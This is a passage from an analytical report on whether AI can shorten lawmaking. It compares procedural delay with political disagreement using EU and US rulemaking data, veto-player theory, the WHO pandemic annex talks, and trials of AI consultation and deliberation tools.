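The choice of row can change an estimate far more than the choice between a tenfold and an unlimited AI speedup. In the invented example, the agency needed 48 months without AI, which matches the average for GAO's 16 rules, and a tenfold speedup of the compressible work left a lag of 16.8 months. If the agency instead needed OSHA's 93 months, with the same share of human-bound work, the same speedup would cut the rulemaking to about 62 months, and the rule would arrive about 47 months after the hazard. If it needed only 30 months, close to Public Citizen's average, the lag would be about five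 months.

### Whether lawmaking is slowing down

Marchant's claim that legal institutions are slowing down can be tested by comparing how long lawmaking has taken over several decades. If it is slowing, the gap between research and lawmaking would widen even if research kept its present pace. The EU has the longest consistent record for a legislature. The overall figure for 2014–2019 in this table is calculated from the averages for each stage.

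| EU acts | 1999–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2014 | 2014–2019 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading (months) | 11 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| Second reading (months) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 39 | 39 |
| All acts (months) | 22 | 21 | 19 | About 20 | 20 |
| Share agreed at first reading | 28% | 72% | 85% | 89% | 86% |

Acts passed at first reading and acts passed at second reading both seem to have become much slower, yet the average for all acts has hardly moved. This could be because negotiators now settle more files at first reading. The averages used to be 11 months at first reading and 24 at second. Suppose a moderately difficult file used to take 20 months and pass at second reading. If negotiators now settle it at first reading, still in 20 months, both averages rise even though no file takes longer, because 20 months is above the old first-reading average and below the old second-reading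 one.

The overall average is therefore the fairer test, and it shows no general slowdown, although it may hide a small one for ordinary laws. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 118 of 415 files in 2019–2024 passed without the usual three-way negotiations, up from 28 of 401 in the previous term. This was partly because lawmakers used the urgent procedure more often, which pulls the average down.

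The US figures look worse. Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) found that economically significant rules finished in 2015 had taken agencies 3.4 years on average, the longest for any year in data going back to 1996. Rules finished in the first half of 2016 had taken 3.8 years. But the 2016 figure is weak evidence of a lasting trend, because it comes from the last year of a presidency, when agencies often clear old work. The averages group rules by the year they were finished, so clearing old work raises them. Among rules that went through White House review between 1999 and 2015, those that completed it during the changes of president in 2000 and 2008 had taken 3.6 years on average, compared with 2.8 at other times.

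OSHA's record goes back further and shows no steady trend in how long standards take. They averaged 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. The agency finished 24 standards in the 1980s, 23 in the 1990s and 10 in the 2000s. For the backlog of hazards without a rule, that last drop in output matters more than the shorter average time, and a study that looked only at durations would miss it.

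Treaty ratification slowed, at least for a time. In the dataset of 255 environmental treaties, a state's odds of ratifying a given treaty in a given year were about 23% lower after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro than before it, controlling for differences such as wealth and trade. States had more treaties to consider by then, since 84 of the 255 opened between 1990 and 2000, compared with 35 in the 1960s. The dataset ends in 2000, so it excludes the Paris Agreement, which half of its eventual parties ratified in under 11 months.

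## Telling procedural delay from political disagreement

Two bills can each take four years to pass for different reasons. The first bill's sponsors may have had the votes from the start but had to wait for hearings and a place on the calendar. The second bill's sponsors may have finished the text in a month and spent the rest of the time looking for a majority. AI could shorten some of the first bill's steps, but faster drafting would do little to speed up the second.

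An assessor can classify a delay as procedural if it would remain even if everyone with a say already agreed, and as political if it would remain even if every step took no time. Some delays would disappear in either case, because they arise only when a rule lets someone block a change and that person wants to block it.

### Veto players on a line

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of veto power in the 1990s and set it out fully in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that has to agree before the law can change. The theory predicts that laws become harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their goals move further apart.

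Suppose politicians are deciding how strictly to control a chemical, on a scale from 0 (no controls) to 10 (a complete ban). The current law is at 2. Each player has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. A lower house whose favourite is 5 will accept anything from 2 to 8, because no point in that range is further from 5 than the current law. In general, a player with favourite point x accepts anything between the current law q and 2x − q, the point equally far from x on the other side.

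| Who has to agree (favourite point) | Policies that all of them accept |
|---|---|
| Lower house (5) | 2 to 8 |
| Lower house (5) and upper house (7) | 2 to 8 |
| Both houses and a president (3) | 2 to 4 |
| Both houses and a president (2.5) | 2 to 3 |
| Both houses, a president (3) and a committee chair (1) | Only the current law |

Adding a veto player either narrows the range or leaves it unchanged. The upper house makes no difference here because it accepts everything the lower house accepts. When the president moves from 3 to 2.5, further from the two houses, the range halves even though the number of players stays the same. The chair wants weaker controls than the current ones and everyone else wants stronger ones, so no change satisfies everyone.

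Suppose somebody uses the chemical in an attack, and every player's favourite point rises by 3. The chair's favourite is now 4, so the chair accepts anything up to 6. The others accept at least that much, so the range reopens to between 2 and 6 without any change in procedure. This fits Marchant's observation that legislatures often act only after a disaster.

A skilled drafter or an AI may find an acceptable text sooner when the range runs from 2 to 4, but if it is empty, no acceptable text exists.

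The theory is better at predicting whether the law can change than how long the change will take. To predict the timing, researchers have to assume that players take longer to find agreement in a narrow range, or that they wait for events to widen it. A single line also leaves out trades between subjects. For example, the chair might accept stricter chemical controls in return for a new road in her district.

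### Tests on statutes and treaties

Tsebelis tested his theory in a 1999 article on laws about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Coalition governments whose parties were further apart politically produced fewer significant laws. But he counted laws without measuring how long they took to pass, and left and right disagree more predictably about working hours than about pathogens.

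The European Union offers a better test of speed, because its voting rules vary by subject and have changed over time. A single national government can veto a proposal when the Council must be unanimous, but not under qualified majority voting. In *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (2000), Heiner Schulz and Thomas König studied thousands of proposals from the 1980s and 1990s and found that they passed sooner under majority voting and later when the European Parliament had a larger role. Jonathan Golub's studies broadly agree on both points. König and Golub disputed each other's data and statistical methods in 2008, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

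Both results fit the theory, but neither isolates the effect of disagreement. Giving the Parliament more power adds a veto player, but also readings and committee meetings that would take time even if everybody agreed. To separate the effects of procedure and disagreement, researchers have to compare proposals that go through the same steps but face different levels of disagreement. König did something close to this in 2007 and found that proposals took longer when governments' preferences diverged more. Heike Klüver and Iñaki Sagarzazu, in *Ideological Congruency and Decision-Making Speed* (2013), found that decisions also took longer when the Commission, Council and Parliament were further apart ideologically.

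Treaties allow another comparison because drafting ends before governments sign, so slow drafting can't explain a delay in ratification. *Delayed Ratification* (2013), by Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson, examines bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Governments have signed hundreds of these treaties without ever bringing them into force. The study found that ratification took longer where domestic political institutions constrained the executive more. Procedure might still explain some of the delay, since a ruler who answers to nobody can ratify with a signature, while a constrained government has to find parliamentary time even for a treaty that nobody opposes.

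### The dispute over ossification

Many American lawyers blame procedure for agencies' slow rulemaking. According to their ossification thesis, courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the 1960s and 1970s that agencies can no longer issue important rules in a reasonable time. The law professor Thomas McGarity made the best-known case for it in 1992, and many of his colleagues came to treat it as fact.

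In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested the claim that extra procedural requirements slow rulemaking, using four decades of records from the US Department of the Interior, which manages public land, national parks and wildlife. They compared about 2,700 rules from before and after the mid-1970s, when the requirements were supposed to have taken hold. In the later period, the department issued over 50% more rules a year and completed 88% of the rules it proposed, compared with 89% before.

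Rulemaking did become slower. Before 1976, about 80% of proposals became final rules within 200 days and 90% within a year. Afterwards, only 40% did so within 200 days and 65% within a year, and it took about two years to reach 90%. Yackee and Yackee accept that the delay is real but doubt that it is excessive. Only 17 rules in their data set took five years or more. The National Park Service's final rules also grew from an average of 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had started to answer public comments properly. In a typical notice from 1959, the department said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented".

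Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, praised the data and rejected the conclusion. He had four main objections:

- The count starts when an agency publishes a proposal, after much of the work is over. A study of 90 air pollution rules found an average of four years before the proposal and only one and a half after it.
- The data combine minor rules with important ones. Ossification affects only controversial rules with high stakes, roughly the hundred or so a year that the White House calls economically significant.
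- The mid-1970s are the wrong dividing line. Courts had already burdened rulemaking by then, and the Supreme Court removed some of the burden in 1973 and 1978.
- Agencies are slow by Congress's own standard. One study found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only 17% of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act.

The first objection is serious. In the Government Accountability Office's figures for workplace safety standards, 54 of the 93 months came before the published draft. But Pierce goes too far when he applies the ratio from the air pollution rules to Interior and concludes that most of its rules really took six to eight years. He starts from two years, by which time about 90% of the later rules were final, but the typical rule took between 200 days and a year. His ratio would stretch that to between two and 3.7 years, and there is little reason to expect a hunting rule to need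 as much preparation as a limit on toxic air pollution.

His second objection matters most for a new hazard, because a first rule on a dangerous chemical or on DNA synthesis is likely to be controversial. It also changes what the ossification thesis claims. If agencies can take an uncontroversial rule through notice and comment in under a year, the basic procedure doesn't take long, and the extra years come from procedure and opposition together. Opponents can sue, so officials spend thousands of hours preparing a proposal that will survive in court. Pierce himself calls the problem one of "high stakes controversies". But controversial rules may also be harder scientifically, and neither side's data separate the delay caused by difficult science from the delay caused by opposition.

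Other studies have mostly failed to find that procedure alone slows agencies down. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) examined rules from across the federal government. According to *In Search of Slowness*, an article by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, the study covered 14,495 rules and estimated that most were finished well within two years of the proposal. Rules that the White House budget office reviewed usually moved faster than others. Review was associated with extra delay only among the few rules that had already taken much longer than usual, which fits the idea that procedure slows a rule when it is in trouble for other reasons.

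Officials may hurry the rules the White House cares about, so this isn't good evidence that review speeds anything up. Coglianese also describes a 2002 study by Stuart Shapiro that matched American states with different procedural hurdles. Party politics affected the pace of rulemaking in those states, but the hurdles did not.

In the latest state-level study, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states. The answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules quickly, and they cast doubt on the idea that procedural oversight holds them back. A survey is a useful addition because agency leaders know about work that never appears in an official register. But they have some reason to describe their own agencies as productive, and they may not think to count the rules they never attempted.

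Pierce's central claim, about the hundred most important federal rules each year, is therefore still unsettled. He admitted in 2012 that nobody had tracked a large set of such rules from start to finish. Public Citizen's later figures cover many of them and confirm that some agencies are very slow, but an average duration can't show whether a lawsuit, a hostile White House or a lack of staff caused the delay.

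### Bills that stall in committee

The same difficulty arises in legislatures. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analysed US bills on AI from 2017 to 2025. It found that only 4.23% reached any terminal outcome and that the main correlates of stalling were procedural bottlenecks. These included legislators' lack of expertise, the difficulty of coordinating many sponsors, and "committee pigeonholing", in which a committee receives a bill and never acts on it.

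The same percentage appears in an earlier study, *From Proposals to Enactment*, whose data are easier to examine. Khan, Rushdi and Akengin collected 150 bills from Congress's website, up to August 2025. They defined the action rate as the number of bills passed or declined divided by the number proposed. Of these bills, 89 stalled in committee, 26 saw no action after introduction, 14 expired, 13 waited on a calendar, three passed and one was declined.

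These numbers don't produce the headline figure of 4.23%. Four out of 150 is 2.7%, and no whole number of bills out of 150 gives 4.23%. The categories also add up to 146, not 150. The error hardly affects the main point, since almost all of the bills failed by any count. But it matters more when Khan and colleagues compare the 4.23% with an action rate of 6.25% for all bills, because that difference is about three bills out of 150. Most bills on every subject die in Congress, so a committee bottleneck can't by itself explain why AI bills would do worse.

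The data also cannot separate procedural delay from lack of support. A bill that sits in committee looks the same whether the chair has no time for it, the chair dislikes it, or most members would vote it down. Khan and colleagues observe that when leaders decide not to act, they kill a bill "just as effectively as a vote against it", which is a political decision made through a procedural power. Their only measures of support are the number of sponsors, whether they come from both parties, and the lead sponsor's party, none of which shows how the other members would have voted.

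Bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (p = 0.027), but this finding could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence against lack of support as a cause of stalling. The model tested 12 factors, and the usual correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.004. The published p-values appear to be uncorrected, since the correction would have raised most of them to 1.

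Counting how many bills pass can also miss measures enacted as part of other bills. Congress enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in January 2021 as part of a large defence bill, after a separate bill with the same purpose had failed to pass.

The 13-year campaign for a US law against genetic discrimination is an example of better evidence. The Senate passed one bill by 95 votes to 0 in 2003 and another by 98 to 0 in 2005, but the House leadership brought neither to a vote. Control of the House changed in January 2007, and that April the House passed a bill by 420 to 3. The procedure was the same before and after the election. A large majority was probably available much earlier, but a few leaders and committee chairs had blocked the legislation. Faster drafting would not have helped, because the Senate had already passed a complete text twice.

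A newer study of state legislatures, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, comes closer to separating the causes. It analysed 1,419 state bills on AI from 2017 to 2026 and modelled two stages separately. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a full-chamber vote, while agreement across parties decided which bills became law. Both kinds of explanation could therefore be right, at different stages. However, leaders choose where to send a bill, and they may pick a committee because they expect it to block the bill. The states also enacted AI laws at eight times the federal rate even though their legislatures have committees too, so having a committee stage can't fully explain Congress's record.

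### Diagnosing the Pandemic Agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but postponed an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. The annex is meant to make countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly, and to give countries a fair share of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from this material. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, as WHO (2026) explained when negotiators asked for more time. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

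Negotiations on the annex began in July 2025 and were supposed to end in time for the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting of member states, in May 2026. The sixth round ended in March without a text, so WHO announced an extra week of talks for late April, which also failed. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex* reported that every member state supported an extension, and on 22 May the Assembly gave the negotiators another year.

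They have since held three more rounds. The eighth, in September, ended without consensus. After the ninth, which finished on 13 November, the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). But they still had not reached agreement, and further rounds are due in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, two years after the Pandemic Agreement was adopted.

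The main obstacle is a disagreement about who gets what, and when. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two models that negotiators have been comparing since July. Under the African countries' Federated Model, the countries that supply pathogens would keep control of the samples and raw data, and users would take on binding obligations early. The European Union's Hybrid Model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with more flexible access.

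They also disagree about contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that applying full obligations from the earliest research could slow the work, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system. By September, almost every regional group that spoke at the opening of the eighth round was calling for contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). That month, EU negotiator Americo Zampetti warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement (Cullinan, *As Pandemic Talks Resume*).

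More drafting help would not settle this, because both sides have already written down what they want. In November the African group still insisted that access and benefits are "two inseparable pillars" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan, speaking for its region, rejected the argument that manufacturers could get the sequences anyway.

Procedure causes some of the delay. The Assembly normally meets once a year, so negotiators who miss the May meeting can lose twelve months. But the Assembly had allowed for a special session as early as the end of 2026, and Buder reports that negotiators thought one unlikely because the core questions were still open. This is strong evidence that the calendar wasn't the main cause.

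The rule that the annex must come before signature probably has a political purpose, though it too looks procedural. A country that wants guaranteed vaccines has more bargaining power while the whole agreement depends on the annex. If members opened the agreement for signature now, they would remove a procedural delay without resolving the dispute.

Even a vote might not help much. WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so no single state can block the annex's adoption. But each state decides for itself whether to ratify, and the system needs both the countries where new pathogens appear and the countries where the large drug companies are, so either group can block it in practice by not ratifying.

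Not all of the time has gone to disagreement. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that several delegations saw no reason to rush in September, given the stakes. The negotiators also have to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", decide which laboratories may take part and work out how to trace a sequence from one database to another. AI could help with these technical questions by comparing drafts or checking definitions for gaps. The two models also overlap, since both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample. A compromise may well exist, and better tools could perhaps help negotiators find it sooner.

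The agreement may not be a good guide to other hazards. Its annex divides valuable goods between rich and poor countries, so one side's gain can be the other's loss. A ban on a new nerve agent would raise fewer such disputes, although governments might still disagree about inspections.

### Signs of each cause

An assessor can't tell from a law's dates alone whether procedure or political disagreement delayed it. Records of its drafts, votes and meetings usually give better clues.

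| Evidence | Suggests procedure | Suggests disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts | The text hardly changes while it waits | The same clauses stay in dispute |
| Uncontroversial measures in the same institution | They take about as long | They pass much sooner |
| A faster route is available | Officials use it and finish early | Nobody can gather enough support to use it |
| The final vote | Large majority, with no late concessions | Narrow majority, or a large one after concessions |
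| The event that ended the delay | A required step or waiting period finished | An election, a disaster or a bargain changed somebody's position |

No single sign is enough to tell procedural delay from political disagreement. The House passed the genetic discrimination bill almost unanimously, which alone would suggest a procedural delay, but the bill moved only after an election replaced the people who had been blocking it. Urgent EU files pass in less than two months, partly because lawmakers choose the urgent procedure mainly for files on which they expect to agree.

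A rule can also be delayed because the agency has nobody free to write it, even if the agency has the power to make the rule and faces little opposition. Yackee and Yackee's federal study found that rules moved faster in departments with larger budgets. A long wait before the first draft, with no sign of a dispute, suggests that the agency is short of staff or gives the rule low priority.

Faster drafting helps most when preparing documents causes the delay. If Pierce is right, officials spend years preparing proposals that can survive a lawsuit. AI could shorten much of that preparation, though it could not shorten a required 60-day comment period. The ossification thesis therefore leaves more room for AI to help than the Yackees' view that procedure is rarely to blame.

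When political disagreement causes the delay, drafting a rule faster does little to bring it into force sooner. In the invented example, AI cut the agency's rulemaking from 48 months to 31.8. Suppose instead that the rule took 48 months because a hostile government blocked it until an election in month 48. AI would let the agency finish its draft much earlier, but the rule would still take effect in month 48. Since AI also cuts the research to 15 months, the lag would be 33 months instead of 16.8.

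AI might still help the parties find a bargain, for example by mediating, but only if some bargain is acceptable to all of them or they can trade concessions on other subjects. A finished draft is also useful to have in reserve. If an election or an attack suddenly changes the parties' positions, legislators can vote on a text that experts have already checked instead of writing one in a hurry.

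## Finding which steps of lawmaking AI can shorten

The case for a widening governance lag assumes that AI shortens lawmaking much less than it shortens research. Officials already use AI to draft rules and sort public comments, so the assumption may be too strong. An assessor can test it by breaking lawmaking into steps and checking whether the length of each step depends on desk work that software can do, a waiting period set by law or the calendar, or the time people need to reach agreement.

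### One rule and one statute, step by step

The table sorts the usual steps of a US agency rule and a federal statute.

| Step | What sets its length | How AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency rule** | | |
| Reviewing evidence and estimating costs | Mostly desk work | Finds and summarises studies, runs calculations |
| Drafting the proposal | Mostly desk work | Writes text once officials have chosen a policy |
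| White House review of significant rules | People | Prepares the file |
| Public comment period | Waiting period | Hardly at all |
| Sorting and answering comments | Mostly desk work | Groups comments and drafts replies |
| Deciding on the final rule | People | Sets out the options |
| Delay before the rule takes effect | Waiting period | Not at all |
| **Statute** | | |
| Drafting the bill | Mostly desk work | Writes and checks text |
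| Committee hearings and amendments | People and the calendar | Briefs members, compares amendments |
| Votes in both chambers | People and the calendar | May suggest a compromise |
| The president's signature | People | Hardly at all |
| Waiting for a new session or an election | Calendar | Not at all |

A tax regulation on reporting sales of cryptocurrencies and other digital assets shows how much room this leaves for AI. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposed it in August 2023 and issued the final version in two parts, in July and December 2024. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) examined a random sample of ten other proposed tax rules and found a median comment period of 61.5 days. If this rule's comment period was typical, it took about two of the 11 months between the proposal and the first part of the final version. Officials had the other nine to read 44,821 comments,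 rewrite the rule and decide what it should require. Nobody has published how they divided that time, so the possible saving is unknown, but much of the work was the kind AI can do.

The waiting periods are also somewhat flexible. Comment periods in GAO's sample ranged from 46 to 92 days, and Congress could shorten the additional 30-day wait usually required before a final rule takes effect.

Drafting help does much less for a disputed statute such as the one against genetic discrimination, which House leaders blocked long after a full text existed. Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold has since used ChatGPT to help write a bill, partly to show what the software could do. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), his colleagues have never voted on it. A Brazilian city, by contrast, enacted an ordinance that ChatGPT had secretly written. Two cases are weak evidence, but in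 both the text was easy to produce, and the outcome depended on whether the other members wanted to pass it.

The assumption that AI barely shortens lawmaking is therefore reasonable for a disputed statute and doubtful for an agency rule.

### What governments have promised and what they have measured

ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation wants to go from an idea to a draft rule ready for White House review in 30 days. One official told colleagues that Google's Gemini should produce a draft rule within 20 minutes. The 30-day target excludes the White House review, the comment period and the final decision. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had a broader plan in 2025. It proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations, according to Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*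 (2026).

Britain has published results for a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. When the UK government announced its first live use in *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, it hoped eventually to save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year. According to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025), Scottish officials also read all 2,000 responses themselves, so the trial saved no reading time. They agreed with Consult most of the time, and the differences barely affected the ranking of themes. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1 for the tool, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found.

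A later, much larger test produced a real saving. Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. By the government's figures, about 500 consultations a year take 75,000 working days, an average of 150 each. Checking took 22 of the 24 hours in the test, so by Amdahl's law even instant sorting would save only two more hours.

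In that test, Consult matched the work of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 55% of the time. These percentages probably measure different things, because if each group had matched Consult on 83% of responses, the groups would have agreed with each other on at least 66%. The figures therefore don't show that Consult is more reliable than the experts.

Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that agencies should use AI only as fast as their staff can check it. A lawyer can easily check an AI's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking the rule against every relevant decision could take as long as doing the research from scratch. Summaries of comments are similarly hard to check, and a court may strike down a rule if the agency failed to answer an important objection. The Centers for Disease Control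 and Prevention and the Department of Transportation already use AI to classify comments, as Lee reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). US law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, which is hard to do if nobody can explain how the software reached its result.

Britain's housing ministry is testing AI on the consultations that councils hold about local plans. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes how staff can spend weeks reading responses before they begin their analysis. None of the published British figures measures whether a rule came into force sooner. A ministry could save 150 days of reading, and the minister could still take a year to act on the summary.

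### The Habermas Machine

A team at Google DeepMind tried to speed up agreement between opponents, which faster reading doesn't do. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's system, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

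Each person in a group of about five privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Group members never talked to each other. One language model then wrote many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statements. Participants ranked those statements and criticised the top one, and the system wrote new versions that took account of the criticism. Each question took about 15 minutes.

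The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 of the groups, an extra member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI would beat an experienced diplomat. The machine took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

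Members of groups also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of members on the two sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read each other's opinions showed no such change, which suggests that the mediation mattered. The mediator may not have to be a machine, though, because views converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won. In about 60% of rounds, participants in the main experiments said that their view hadn't changed.

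The system's statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Tessler and colleagues then recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for three one-hour online sessions on nine questions. Opinion shifted in a common direction on five of them, including the size of the prison population and asylum policy. It didn't shift on Brexit, where most people had long since taken sides. The system couldn't check facts, and the sessions left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly would normally hear.

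### From five strangers to a legislature

Some of the same researchers have since considered how to handle larger groups. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then repeating the process with clusters of tables. They haven't tested this. They warn that a system that seeks approval from a very large group may produce short, bland statements, and that people could misstate their opinions to sway the result. They also say it is an open question whether participants would act in good faith when something real was at stake. They consider using AI mediation to negotiate laws or treaties more speculative than its other uses.

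Reading and writing still take up people's time, however fast the mediator works. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this limit by letting an AI agent deliberate on each user's behalf. The agents' opinions were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions that came from interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, but it points to a serious risk that agents might agree quickly because they share a language model's habits, while the people they represent still disagree.

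Legislatures differ from these groups in two ways that affect speed. The groups can agree on a statement by leaving out whatever divides them, but a statute on a toxic chemical has to set a limit and a penalty. Legislators also answer to parties, donors and voters, so a legislator who privately likes a compromise may still vote against it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly that research on AI and deliberation is based on disinterested individuals, while real politics depends on organised groups with lasting interests. Such groups accept compromises partly because they expect to deal with each other again. In the essay's main example, doctors, patients and donor families argued for a decade (Tessler, Evans and colleagues say 20 years) over the US system for allocating donated kidneys before reaching a rough consensus. The essay also describes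 a Minnesota coalition of religious groups, childcare providers and others that stayed together long enough to help pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-vote majority in the state senate.

Some critics reject agreement as a goal of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never said deliberation should aim at consensus.

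The experiments therefore give little reason to expect AI to settle disputes between organised interests, but more reason to expect it to help parties who want a deal and can't find the wording.

### More comments for the same few readers

People outside government can use AI too, and it lets them write comments with less effort than officials need to read them. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for Southern California considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 of the comments opposing the plan came from an AI-powered campaign platform, according to *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The board rejected the plan. The comments may have influenced the vote, but nobody can tell whether the plan would have passed without them.

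AI-written comments are harder to process than the template comments of older mass campaigns. When interest groups gave supporters a template for commenting on a US tax credit for clean hydrogen, officials received 29,989 comments, many of which they could group together. AI can word the same point differently for each sender. *DOCKET* (2026) notes that such rewriting defeats a standard method of finding near-duplicates and that reliable detection remains unsolved. The IRS told GAO that it can't identify AI-written comments and has to consider every unique comment, whether a person or AI wrote it.

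At two minutes each, one person would need about 37 working weeks to read the 44,821 comments on the digital asset rule. But officials told GAO that they had enough staff at the time, so the volume hadn't substantially changed their timetable. So far, the evidence that AI comments add work is better than the evidence that they delay rules. An agency with fewer staff might be delayed. If extra reading added four months to the rulemaking in the invented example, AI would still have shortened it from 48 months to 35.8, but the lag behind the hazard would grow from 16.8 months to 20.8.

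Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). A 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would instead have agencies label mass comments and would require policies on computer-generated ones. Labelling seems safer, since screening could exclude a real person who used AI to explain a real problem. Under either approach, regulators might still change a rule because of a convincing story that AI made up, a risk that Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* raises.

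AI-written bills probably add less work than AI-written comments on agency rules. Members of Congress already introduce thousands of bills that no committee considers, and a chair can easily ignore one more, whereas an agency that ignores an important comment may lose in court.

### What the slow steps protect

Some of the slow steps in lawmaking serve a purpose. Hearings, for example, gather information. At an IRS hearing in July 2025 on taxing income from cloud computing, one of the two speakers pointed out that the proposal could affect real estate investment trusts. Officials questioned the speaker, and the senior reviewer said the answers had helped. Votes and ratification provide consent that only the people voting or ratifying can give. Second readings and reviews let lawmakers correct mistakes before a law binds anyone. *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay by Enow, argues that slow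 democratic procedures often reveal risks that hurried ones miss, but it offers no measurements.

Slow procedures may also help the losing side accept the result, an acceptance political scientists call losers' consent. A side that has been heard and expects to win in the future has more reason to obey a law than to resist it.

AI might help with this too. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used an AI interviewer to record people's experiences of issues such as the minimum wage. It completed more than 90 interviews of 45 minutes in two days. In an experiment, 181 people faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore other participants' recorded experiences rated the process as more legitimate and reported more trust. But they had lost only a vote in an experiment, which is easier to accept than a law that closes one's business.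 Slowness doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Congress struck down the December part of the digital asset rule in spring 2025, despite all those comments and 16 months of work.

The best-known account of how acceleration affects such procedures is the political theorist William Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). He argued that the separation of powers assumes legislatures will deliberate slowly about general rules for the future, courts will judge past events, and the executive will act quickly in the present. As economic and social life speeds up, a deliberating legislature looks too slow, and power shifts to the executive. He saw this as a danger to democracy and a reason to reform legislatures. On his account, a new hazard might be regulated quickly, but by a president or minister instead of a parliament.

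Hartmut Rosa, a German sociologist, is more pessimistic. In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, he argues that democratic politics is falling behind technology and the economy. Citizens need time to form opinions, organise and bargain. They need more of it as societies become more diverse and share fewer assumptions, but faster change leaves them less. Governments then react to events, and many decisions pass to courts, markets and experts. If Rosa is right, the human-bound part of lawmaking will grow, and the invented example is too optimistic in holding it at 30 months.

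The EU's record gives Rosa's view little support, because the average time to pass an act has stayed close to 20 months since 1999. But lawmakers may have kept that pace by settling more of their differences in private before the first vote, which would fit his wider worry about democratic debate.

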